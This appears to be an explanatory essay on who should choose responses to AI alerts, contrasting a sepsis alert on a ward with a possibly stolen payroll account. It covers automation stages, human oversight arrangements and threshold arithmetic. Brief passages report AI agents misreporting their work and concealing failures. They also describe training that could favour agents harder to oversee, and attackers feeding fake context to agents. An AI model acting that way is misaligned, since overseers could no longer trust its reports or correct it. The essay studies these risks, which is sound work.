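# Human oversight of AI decisions in cyber security and medicine: who should choose the response when an AI flags a problem

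## How an AI alert becomes a decision in a hospital and a security team

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity of monitoring and intervening, and measures its effectiveness by how far it makes harm rarer or less severe. In medicine and cyber security, oversight often concerns how to respond to an alert, a message that something may be wrong and may need action. A detection system sends the alert when it picks up signs of illness or intrusion. A person or an automated system must then decide whether to treat the patient, lock the account, look further, wait or do nothing.

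A common view is that the AI should raise the alarm and a person should choose the response. This section examines that view by comparing a hospital with a security team. Both rely on detectors that often raise false alarms, and both can lose a great deal through delay. But a doctor can examine the patient in person, while a security analyst faces an opponent who may be hiding and may need only minutes to do damage. The two cases below are invented, but their options come from current medical guidelines and product manuals.

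### A ward patient with possible sepsis

A 71-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At 14:00 a nurse measures her temperature (38.4 °C), pulse (112), breathing rate (22 a minute) and systolic blood pressure (104), and enters them in the patient's electronic record. Her blood oxygen is normal and she is fully awake. The laboratory has already added that morning's blood test results.

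Software such as TREWS, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, reads the patient's record as staff add to it. TREWS grew out of work by Suchi Saria's group at Johns Hopkins University. According to Scientific American, the group's original program searched a patient's record for factors that raise the risk of sepsis, combined them with current vital signs and laboratory tests, and produced a score showing which patients were likely to go into septic shock. Sepsis is a reaction to infection so strong that it damages the body's own organs. In septic shock, its most dangerous form, blood pressure falls too low to supply the organs with enough blood. On the invented ward, the patient's score passes the hospital's threshold, and an alert appears on the doctor's screen. So far people have only taken measurements and typed them in, but the score includes any errors they made, such as a breathing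 rate the nurse guessed in a hurry.

The doctor examines her. Fever and a fast pulse after surgery can come from an infection, the operation itself or a clot in the lung. Alongside their own judgement, British clinicians use a score called NEWS2, which adds points for each abnormal vital sign. This patient's four readings add up to six. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, counts a score of five or six with a suspected infection as moderate risk. The next steps for such a patient in NICE's *Managing suspected sepsis* are blood tests and a clinician's review within the hour.

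The doctor then has three options. The first is to start antibiotics and fluids immediately. If the alert was false, the patient gets antibiotics she did not need, which can cause side effects and contribute to resistance, and the fluids may strain her heart. Colleagues who read "sepsis" in her notes may also not look for the clot.

The doctor can instead investigate first. At moderate risk, NICE guidance lets the clinician consider delaying antibiotics for up to three hours while gathering information and talking to a senior colleague. If a blood test shows lactate above 2 mmol per litre, a sign that tissues are short of blood, the guidance moves the patient to the high-risk track, with antibiotics within one hour. If the alert was a false alarm, investigating first uses little beyond some tests and a doctor's time, which other patients also need. If she does have sepsis, the hours spent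 investigating have delayed her treatment.

The doctor can also hold off and keep watching. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), an international panel of specialists, suggests this for patients who are unlikely to have an infection and are not in shock. The risk in waiting is that she does have sepsis, and her organs begin to fail before anyone checks her again.

Even when an alert is correct, clinicians must still decide how soon to give antibiotics and how much fluid to give. The campaign calls for antibiotics within an hour for probable sepsis, and within three hours for possible sepsis without shock if clinicians still suspect it after a rapid work-up. Its panel rated the certainty of the evidence for both timings "very low". Kathryn Pendleton, an intensive-care physician at the University of Minnesota, told CHEST Physician that the new guideline had somewhat relaxed the one-hour target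 and moved to a risk-based approach. The campaign and NICE differ on fluids. For septic shock, the campaign suggests at least 30 ml per kilogram in three hours, or 2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient. NICE recommends starting with 250 ml at a time and seeking senior advice if 1,000 ml has not helped enough.

Once the doctor has chosen, a nurse sets up the drip.

### A staff account that may be stolen

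A payroll clerk at a manufacturing company signs in from the office at 16:50. At 17:35 someone signs in to the same account from a city 3,000 kilometres away, using the right password and a browser the clerk has never used, and starts downloading files.

The company uses a Microsoft service that checks for suspicious log-ins. Microsoft describes "user risk" as the probability that someone has compromised an account. The service raises a detection only when the password was correct, since a wrong guess is not evidence of theft. The clerk's risk level jumps, and an alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the company's networks, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts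 review alerts first, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents that need more work, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden intruders and do forensics.

A Tier 1 analyst opens the alert. Microsoft's *How To* guide for investigating risk lists the checks, which are whether the clerk is travelling, whether the address belongs to the company's own VPN (a private connection that can make an employee appear to be somewhere else), whether the company knows the device, and whether the account has just downloaded an unusual amount. The analyst can also ask the clerk, but a telephone call is safer than email or chat because Microsoft warns that an intruder may control those accounts.

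The analyst can mark the sign-in as safe or dismiss the alert as real but harmless, which is correct when the company has hired testers to attack it. The stronger options are to reset the password, which also ends any open session, or to block the account.

A needless reset takes the clerk a few minutes, but a needless block on the evening before payday may mean that several hundred people get their wages late. If the intruder is real, waiting gives them time to redirect salaries or to write to colleagues in the clerk's name. Marking a real intrusion as safe also clears the user's risk status and makes the service relearn what normal use of the account looks like, which may then include the intruder's habits.

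### Four stages of automation

Engineers had a vocabulary for this division of work well before the current generation of AI. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four kinds of task that a machine can take over:

| Stage | Ward patient | Payroll account |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collecting vital signs and test results | Logging the time, place and device of each sign-in |
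| Analysing it | Estimating the risk of sepsis | Estimating the risk that someone has stolen the account |
| Selecting an action | Antibiotics now, tests first, or watch | Mark safe, dismiss, reset or block |
| Carrying it out | Giving the drug | Ending the sessions, locking the account |

Each stage can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level of automation can differ between stages. For example, a doctor may choose a drug that an automatic pump then delivers.

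In these terms, the common view is that machines should gather and analyse information as completely as they can, and a person should select the action. This view does not rule out a machine carrying out the action afterwards. Parasuraman and colleagues did not offer this as a general rule. They asked designers to consider first how a given arrangement affects human performance, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious its consequences are. Laboratory studies have since examined whether the machine should hand over to a person between analysis and selection.

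The same distinction applies to alerts. Some report a state, such as "Risk of sepsis: 34%", while others recommend an action, such as "Start broad-spectrum antibiotics". If the alert only reports a state, the doctor has to come up with the options and compare them. If it recommends an action, the system has already done part of the selecting, and the doctor accepts or overrides the recommendation. An override is a person's decision not to follow an alert or recommendation.

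An alert worded as a report can become a recommendation if a standing rule links it to a response. NICE's *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2025) ties a NEWS2 score of seven or more, with a suspected infection, to antibiotics within an hour. A doctor who sees a seven on the screen knows what the hospital expects, even if no drug appears beside it. The guideline is not mandatory, and it leaves professionals to weigh it against the patient's needs, preferences and values.

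### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, nothing happens until a person approves or chooses the response, so the payroll account stays open until the analyst acts. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts and a person can watch, stop or reverse it. Microsoft also sells this kind of system, called automatic attack disruption, which can cut a suspicious device off from the network or suspend a compromised account by itself. Analysts can then review what it did and release the device or re-enable the user, as Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains. Automatic response is the broader term for any action a system takes on its own alert without waiting for a person, whether or not anyone is watching.

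Being on the loop is most useful when the action can be reversed. Microsoft's endpoint security product lets analysts undo most automatic clean-up actions after a false alarm, but not commands that staff ran in a live remote session. A doctor can cancel the next dose of an antibiotic but cannot take back one already given.

A company can choose a response long before an alert by setting a policy that requires the owner of any high-risk account to verify their identity a second time and change their password. Microsoft recommends such "self-remediation" as the first step wherever it is available. Under that policy, the payroll case might never reach the analyst. A person would have chosen the response, perhaps months earlier and for every account at once. It still counts as automatic under the definitions used here, because nobody looked at this clerk and this sign-in before the system acted.

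People can also oversee AI less directly. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that marks possible bleeding on brain scans. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews its flags and decides what to do for the patient, while a senior radiologist audits those decisions and safety officers watch for drift in the tool's performance. The dispute over who should choose the response concerns the doctor who reviews the flags. That doctor has to meet a difficult condition. Gaube and colleagues say people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to change it.

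### How detectors fail, and how people fail with them

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real problems it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. The doctor most wants to know a third number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 40 of the 50 septic patients and 95 of the other 950, so only 40 of its 135 alerts, about 30%, are correct.

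Whether a 30% chance of a real problem is enough to act on depends on the response. The action threshold is the probability of a real problem above which acting is better than not acting. It is low for resetting a password and much higher for locking out the payroll clerk the day before payday.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine when it is wrong, takes two forms. A person may follow wrong advice, as when the doctor treats for sepsis because of the alert and overlooks signs of a clot. Or a person may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an analyst never checks an account that raised no alert.

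Alert fatigue, the decline in attention among people who receive many false or unhelpful alerts, has the opposite effect. Security teams receive many such alerts. Ndichu and colleagues cite one large operation where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a true attack. They report that analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts or by skimming for those a tool has rated severe.

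### What language models add

Older detectors produce a score, and the analyst does the investigation. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now do much of that investigation. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) tests whether they can query security logs on their own and tell true alarms from false ones. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one model plans the search and proposes whether the alarm is true or false, with supporting records and a confidence value between 0 and 1. A separate component without a language model runs the queries. Security staff in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) described simpler uses, such as making sense of a log file from an unfamiliar device or summarising the day's reports on new threats.

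*ProvAgent* (2026) argues that language models should work as active analysts with real investigative authority instead of as advisers inside a fixed procedure. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) covers agents that also take defensive actions, some semi-autonomously and some fully autonomously. In CAGE-2, a simulated network-defence challenge, an agent built purely on a language model matched the strongest entry trained by trial and error in the simulation.

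All this blurs the boundary between flagging a problem and choosing a response. If the team closes every alert labelled a false alarm and nobody looks again, the model has in effect chosen to do nothing, even though its verdict is formally only analysis. Explanations blur the boundary too. Microsoft's Copilot for Security gives customers a written summary of why a user's risk went up and guidance on how to respond. An analyst who opens the payroll clerk's alert may find the investigation finished and a password reset proposed before forming an opinion of the case. The analyst still makes the final click, so the arrangement remains human-in-the-loop, but much of the work of selecting an action is already done.

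## Arguments for and against leaving the choice of action to people

People who want a human to make the final choice of action give five main reasons. Each reason has its own premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the others. Several also support weaker oversight than a human-in-the-loop, such as having a person set the rules beforehand.

### What the patient wants and the business can bear

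An alert estimates how likely it is that something is wrong. Choosing a response also requires judging how bad each possible outcome would be. That judgement belongs to the people who will live with the outcome, or to someone acting for them, so a person should choose. For example, two patients may each have a 30% chance of sepsis, but one wants every available treatment and the other has asked for comfort care only. Similarly, the payroll clerk's sign-in log doesn't show how serious it would be for the company to pay its staff a day late.

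But the alert already reflects people's value judgments. When a hospital sets the threshold for its sepsis software, it chooses how many false alarms to accept for each case it catches. Engineers make other choices that doctors never see. In Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position*, the computer engineer Ali Etemad explains that the choice of training algorithm can make a model more or less biased even when the data and the model stay the same. Deciding whether to make a model fairer also involves values, because one way to do it, Etemad adds, is to make the model worse for the group it serves best.

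A threshold, though, is the same for every patient in a hospital, whereas a doctor can ask each patient what she wants. How much that matters depends on whether people can state their values in advance. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that once people can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster and take more factors into account. A company can decide in advance that stopping a thief is always worth the risk of a needless password reset. A surgical patient may not know what she prefers until a doctor explains the options, so the argument from values is much stronger in hospitals.

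### Facts the detector lacks

Detectors work only from the data that reach them, and relevant facts often exist only in someone's memory. The clerk's strange sign-in may come from a tester whom the company hired that week, or the ward patient may have told the night nurse that she refuses any more drips. If such a fact can settle the case, the person who knows it should choose the response. The research firm ISG raised a similar concern after the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, warning that AI can recommend changes to a system without accounting for what else in the company depends on it. ISG advised testing, approval steps and a plan for undoing the change.

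Organisations can give the software the facts it lacks. A company can enter its test dates in a calendar that the software reads, and a hospital can record a patient's refusal of treatment in a field that changes the alert. Language models can also read notes that staff write in ordinary prose.

Bainbridge observed that operating procedures cannot cover every possibility, so managers expect operators to fill the gaps. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which takes up her theme, argues that specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their own safety measures would work without it.

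In security, the added context may also come from the intruder. Someone who controls the clerk's mailbox could fake a message about a planned test. OpenAI advises companies that deploy AI agents to assume that context is untrusted and not to let context alone authorise consequential actions. An analyst could also be fooled by the message, but could telephone the clerk to check it.

This argument for leaving the choice to people assumes that the person choosing knows the relevant local facts. A Tier 1 analyst who works nights for an outside contractor may never have seen the company's test schedule. It would then help to ask someone who has, and software can send that question as well as an analyst can.

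### Someone to answer for the result

One argument for leaving the choice to people is that someone should have to explain a harmful response and face the consequences, which software cannot do. Benjamin Kwan, a neuroradiologist at Queen's University, takes this view of decisions about whether medical trainees progress, for which committees now use language models to summarise evaluations. "I don't think we should ever replace the human in these decisions," Kwan says. According to the university's article, delegating a decision makes responsibility harder to trace but does not remove it.

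The premises show only that someone must answer for the decision, which could be the manager who bought the system or the committee that wrote the policy. Blaming the person at the screen is fair only if that person could have acted differently. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, cite four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. The overseer needs understanding and control, which Gaube and colleagues also require, as well as command of their own conduct (which a tired or drunk person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. An analyst with a hundred alerts left in the shift and no authority to block a director's account fails at least one of these conditions.

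In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a human operator with limited control can take the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. The press blamed human error. The chain of failures had begun with a blocked pipe that had caused trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

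Sometimes the manufacturer is blamed instead of the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits were against its manufacturer. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of the accidents, and because only patients' reports of pain could have told the technicians that the machine had malfunctioned. A doctor who dismisses a correct sepsis alert could not claim the same ignorance, because the warning was on the screen. Elish describes how the public assigns blame, and a court may decide differently.

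In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the checking they require. The policies still make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because a human reviewer seems to prevent harm. This gives agencies a false sense of security and lets them and their suppliers shift the blame. A hospital could make the same mistake by buying a weak sepsis detector because it expects a doctor to check every alert.

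A defender of human choice can accept these criticisms and ask for better working conditions. It is reasonable to hold analysts answerable if they have time, direct access to the logs and authority to act. If they lack any of these, the argument from accountability implies that whoever designed the arrangement should be answerable instead. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

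### A second judgement

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who had to respond, decided that a real attack was unlikely, partly because five missiles were so few. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* uses the story to argue for human review. People and machines make different mistakes, so a person who checks the machine will catch some errors that it cannot.

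The same article warns against drawing broad conclusions from one incident. Nobody knows how often warning systems correctly avoided raising false alarms. People might also have done more good earlier, by designing a system that could tell clouds from missiles.

A reviewer can also add errors. Suppose a system proposes the wrong response in 10 of 100 cases. The reviewer corrects 6 of the 10 but also overturns 9 of the 90 correct proposals, so errors rise from 10 to 13. Experiments have found that people can lower an AI's accuracy in this way. The review may still be worthwhile if the six corrected errors were much more dangerous than the nine new ones.

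The second judgement can catch different errors only if it is at least partly independent. Petrov, for example, drew on knowledge from outside the warning system. If the ward nurse guessed the patient's breathing rate, a doctor will repeat the software's mistake unless they count the breaths themselves instead of relying on the record.

People also judge less independently when they see the machine's answer first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. In other work cited in the paper, experienced programmers overseeing AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Other studies, however, have found agents misreporting their own work and concealing failures.

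One remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. The payroll analyst would read the raw sign-in records and note a preferred response before opening the AI's summary. This takes extra time on every alert, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI.

### The skill to take over

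All automated systems sometimes fail, and a person may then have to take over. People lose skills they do not use, so they should stay in practice by making decisions while the system is working.

Bainbridge's observations of industrial plants support the premise about skill. An experienced operator may lose skill after a long time watching an automated process. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. People who controlled a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. A takeover requires more skill than routine operation because something is usually wrong.

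Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board, followed this pattern. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot could no longer work and the pilots had to take control. One of the two junior pilots raised the nose, but recovering from the stall required lowering it. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Elish notes that both junior pilots had flown mostly in Airbus aircraft, where pilots spend more time monitoring than flying. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Elish adds that highly automated systems have made air travel much safer overall, so the loss of skill has to be weighed against that gain.

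Keeping a person in the loop preserves skill only if that person makes decisions. Often the person is left only to watch, which people do badly. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because human judgement was not good enough, a person who must then judge whether the computer's decisions are right has, in Bainbridge's words, "an impossible task".

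Mitchell and colleagues argue that current AI agents make this worse. An agent produces plans and actions faster than its user can read them, and it repeatedly asks for permission to continue. The user starts approving without reading closely, loses touch with the work, and becomes less able to spot mistakes. They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when training the next version, and tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favour agents that are harder to oversee.

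The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Much of the evidence for declining skill comes from other kinds of automation, from programmers' accounts of their own work, and from tasks such as essay writing, where early results link language model use to reduced brain connectivity. None of this evidence measures how well an analyst responds to an intrusion.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already running. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can be wrong, and that using them takes the same attention that reviewers lose as they tire. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that training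 on human preferences would pass the judgement of tired reviewers on to the AI.

They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI, rather than removing people from decisions. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether the reviewer is still paying attention. Bainbridge likewise proposed a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. A security team can rehearse on recordings of old attacks, so the need to maintain skills is a stronger reason for regular practice than for sending every live alert through a person. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to act.

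### Attackers who move faster than reviewers

In cyber security, an attacker may finish before anyone has read the alert, an objection to leaving the choice to people that has no close parallel in medicine. Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, told the RSAC security conference in March 2026 that a human in the loop is "just too slow" against an attack by AI agents, according to IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026). *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) reports that deSouza told the same panel a breach can now take as little as thirty seconds. Google Cloud sells security products and has an interest in making these claims. But if an attack does take thirty seconds, an analyst who needs five minutes to reach the payroll clerk by telephone cannot stop it.

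Although Bainbridge was writing about how automation weakens operators, she reached the same conclusion about very fast failures. A process that can fail within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. She also distinguished processes that a machine can simply shut down from those that someone must stabilise, such as an aircraft in flight. Software can often disconnect a suspicious laptop with little disruption, but a patient with sepsis is more like the aircraft because someone must stabilise them.

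Speed is therefore a good argument for automatic containment, but not for automating every later decision. Once the software has ended the intruder's session, a person can take an hour to decide whether to wipe the clerk's computer or tell the staff that their bank details have leaked.

A human-on-the-loop arrangement also requires someone who can stop the system quickly. In an early preview of a 2026 poll, the professional association ISACA found that 56% of respondents did not know how fast they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer, though even an hour is a long time if the system is wrongly locking accounts.

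### Three positions on how much people should decide

Much of the debate in 2026 is about AI agents in general, including those that write code or move money. The same arguments apply to alerts when an agent investigates them and proposes or carries out the response.

Some want a human to decide every case. Kwan holds this view of decisions about medical trainees. In security, *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* (Sarginson, 2026) calls for human authorisation that a company can verify. Others are wary of removing people but do not insist on a human in every decision. David Boda, chief security and resilience officer at the British lender Nationwide, told a panel that he would not let an agent lead his defences today but should prepare for the possibility because criminals will adopt the technology. Erez Yalon of the software security company Checkmarx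 told IT Brew that many organisations are not mature enough to let AI control their security.

A middle position is that people should decide only when the stakes are high or the action is hard to reverse. Security leaders at Black Hat in August 2026 asked for human oversight of high-risk actions, according to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026). ISACA describes an emerging model in which agents must obtain a person's cryptographic signature before transferring money, deploying code or accessing sensitive data. Mitchell and colleagues favour similar limits because such limits save the reviewer's attention for decisions that need it. For the payroll account, the software would reset the password by itself, and an analyst would decide whether to block the clerk the day before payday.

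A small study by Faas and colleagues offers some support for selective review. In their workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases.

If people decide only the exceptional cases, and the AI's own risk score is used to select those cases, no one will review an attack that the AI rates as harmless. To judge when the human can be removed, Randall Degges of the software company Snyk suggests that a company log the AI's decisions, have a person review whether they would have made the same ones, and calculate a score. The closer the score gets to 100%, the more confident the company can be in removing the human. But overall agreement is a poor measure when attacks are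 rare. If only one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, software that closes every alert will agree with a perfect reviewer 99.99% of the time and still miss the attack. The company would have to score the real attacks separately, and it might have very few of them.

Those at the other end want people to set policy and audit the results while the system acts. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (August 2026) reported that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands and that human approval is not always advisable. Emma Smith, Vodafone's global security chief, had said at RSAC in March that companies rely most on technical, automated controls that they can prove over time, and that a human in the loop is not a long-term solution for operations at scale. PayPal's Shaun Khalfan said the company had already removed human-led defences in "some high-confidence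 use cases". Under this approach, the main decision left to people is how much an agent may do alone. According to SC Media, Ben Hanson of the security company Zenity told Black Hat that the right goal is "least agency", meaning that companies should limit an agent's freedom to act as well as its access to data.

Green also moves the main human decision to an earlier point, but his aim is to stop agencies from using a reviewer as an excuse for a bad system, not to remove a bottleneck as Smith and deSouza want. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it and to show evidence that any proposed human check works. The public would then review that justification.

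Auditors can look for patterns that nobody would notice in a single case, such as a detector that performs worse for one group of patients. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and treat it as an addition to real-time checks on individual outputs. However, it finds mistakes only after they have happened, so an audit at the end of the month would come too late to help a patient whose sepsis the software missed.

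## What false alarms, costs and delay imply for human review

Several arguments for and against human choice depend on how often alerts are false, how much harm a wrong response does, and how much harm occurs while an alert waits for a person. The worked examples below use simple arithmetic to connect these quantities. The numbers in them are illustrative, while measured figures have a named source.

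### Rare problems make most alerts false

Suppose a company's computers record 1,000,000 events a day, and 20 of them belong to an attack. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% flags 18 of the 20. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,980 events. Only 18 of the 1,018 alerts are real, which is a positive predictive value of 1.8%. At ten minutes per alert, reading one day's alerts would take about 170 hours, or about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

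The example is based on one in Axelsson's 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base rate is how common a problem is before any alert, and the fallacy is overlooking it. Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

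An alert multiplies the odds of a real problem by the detector's sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate. For this very good detector, that is 90% divided by 0.1%, or 900. But the odds start at about 1 to 50,000, so an alert raises them to only 1 to 56. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would still leave the positive predictive value below 2%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to 15%.

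Hospital software can look for a much more common problem. Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. It flags 56 of the 70 patients with sepsis and misses 14. It also flags about 140 of the 930 patients without sepsis, so about 29% of its alerts are correct. An alert multiplies the odds that a patient has sepsis by only about five, so this detector is much weaker than the company's. Its alerts are still 16 times as likely to be correct, because sepsis is 3,500 times as common among these patients as attacks are among the company's events.

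The numbers are larger in real security work. CrowdStrike narrows 14 million leads a day to about 36,000 customer notifications a year, according to its *2026 Threat Hunting Report*.

Further evidence can raise the probability that an alert is real before anyone chooses a response. Suppose an unfamiliar device is 14 times as common in real intrusions as in false alarms. Finding one would raise the probability for the security alert from 1.8% to about 20%. Software can check for the device as well as an analyst can, so a low positive predictive value is a reason to investigate further, but not necessarily to have a human do it.

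### How likely a problem must be before acting pays

The action threshold can be calculated from what each kind of mistake costs. Let B be the benefit of acting on a real problem, which is the harm prevented minus any harm the action does. Let C be the cost of acting on a false one, and p the probability that the problem is real. Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. On average it beats doing nothing when pB is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

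p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the threshold.

Suppose the 20% alert concerns an employee's laptop. Cutting it off from the network by mistake does 1 unit of harm, say half an hour of the employee's time, and stopping a real intruder there prevents 50. The threshold is 1/51, about 2%, so the company should isolate the laptop. Now suppose the alert concerns a server that holds customer records and that most of the staff use. Isolating it by mistake does 100 units of harm, and stopping a real intruder prevents 200. The threshold is 100/300, about 33%, so at 20% the company should leave the server connected unless it learns more. Isolating the server requires stronger evidence even though an intruder can do more damage there, because the benefit of acting is four times as large as on the laptop but the harm from a mistake is a hundred times as large.

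At 1.8%, the original alert is just below even the laptop's threshold. If every alert concerned a different laptop, automatic isolation would disconnect about 1,000 employees a day by mistake.

Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H). This is the same formula, with C replaced by H, the harm of treating a healthy person.

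Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment. Suppose treating 100 people who have a disease prevents ten serious complications, and treatment seriously harms one person in 100, sick or healthy. A patient who minds a complication and a treatment harm equally should accept treatment if the chance of disease is above 10%. For a patient who minds the treatment harm four times as much, the threshold is 40%. At a 29% chance of disease, the first should accept treatment and the second should refuse it. This illustrates the argument from patients' values, because the right response differs even though both patients have the same score.

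Doctors seldom use the formula, partly because its thresholds can look implausibly far from the ones they follow in practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that people have sometimes misapplied it. The formula requires the probability of disease and the harm from disease to be separate quantities. But some diagnoses, such as a recurrent blood clot, are themselves the event that treatment should prevent, so using the formula for them counts the same harm twice. Sepsis may raise a similar problem, because organ damage is part of its definition.

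In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) used the same threshold to decide which security alerts to pass on for investigation. They assumed that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. They simulated decisions on a public set of network records. With one of their two detection models, passing on alerts scored at 50% or more missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms. Correcting the model's probabilities and using the 9% threshold reduced the misses to 77, while false alarms rose to 18,007. With each miss counted as ten false alarms, the weighted total of errors fell by 93%.

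The simulation involved no analysts, and it largely avoided the problem of rarity because its data contained tens of thousands of attacks. It does illustrate how costly an arbitrary cut-off such as 50% can be. The threshold works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 20 of every 100 alerts scored at 20% are real. A model calibrated on data full of attacks will overstate the danger on a network where attacks are rare, unless someone adjusts it.

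### What a reviewer gains and loses

At 20%, software should not isolate the server automatically, but a person could investigate and then decide. Suppose the reviewer correctly dismisses a share s of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses a share m of the real ones. During the review, a real attacker does extra damage worth L.

Compare this with software that acts on every alert at once. When the alert is false, review saves C in a share s of cases. When it is real, review loses the whole benefit B in a share m of cases and loses L in the rest. The average gain from review, per alert, is:

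(1 − p)sC − p[mB + (1 − m)L]

In practice, s depends on whether the reviewer can get information the detector didn't have, for example by phoning the payroll clerk. The share m covers mistakes such as believing an intruder's cover story. L depends on the whole delay, including time in the queue, so an alert that waits an hour for a ten-minute check delays the defenders by 70 minutes.

Let p be 20%, s 80%, m 10% and L 20 units. For the server, review saves 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64 units on false alarms. It loses 0.2 × (0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 20) = 7.6 units on real attacks, so the net gain is about 56 units per alert. For the laptop, review saves 0.64 units and loses 4.6, so the company is about 4 units worse off for each alert it sends to a person.

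Comparing human review with automatic action can make review look better than it is, because automatic action may itself be a poor choice. The table therefore compares both policies with doing nothing.

| Average result per alert, in units | Do nothing | Isolate automatically | Review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0 | +9.2 | +5.2 |
| Records server | 0 | −40 | +16.4 |

For the server, 40 of the 56 units come from not isolating it on weak evidence, which the company could achieve by switching off the automatic response. The reviewer adds the other 16.4. For the laptop, review is better than ignoring the alert but worse than letting the software act.

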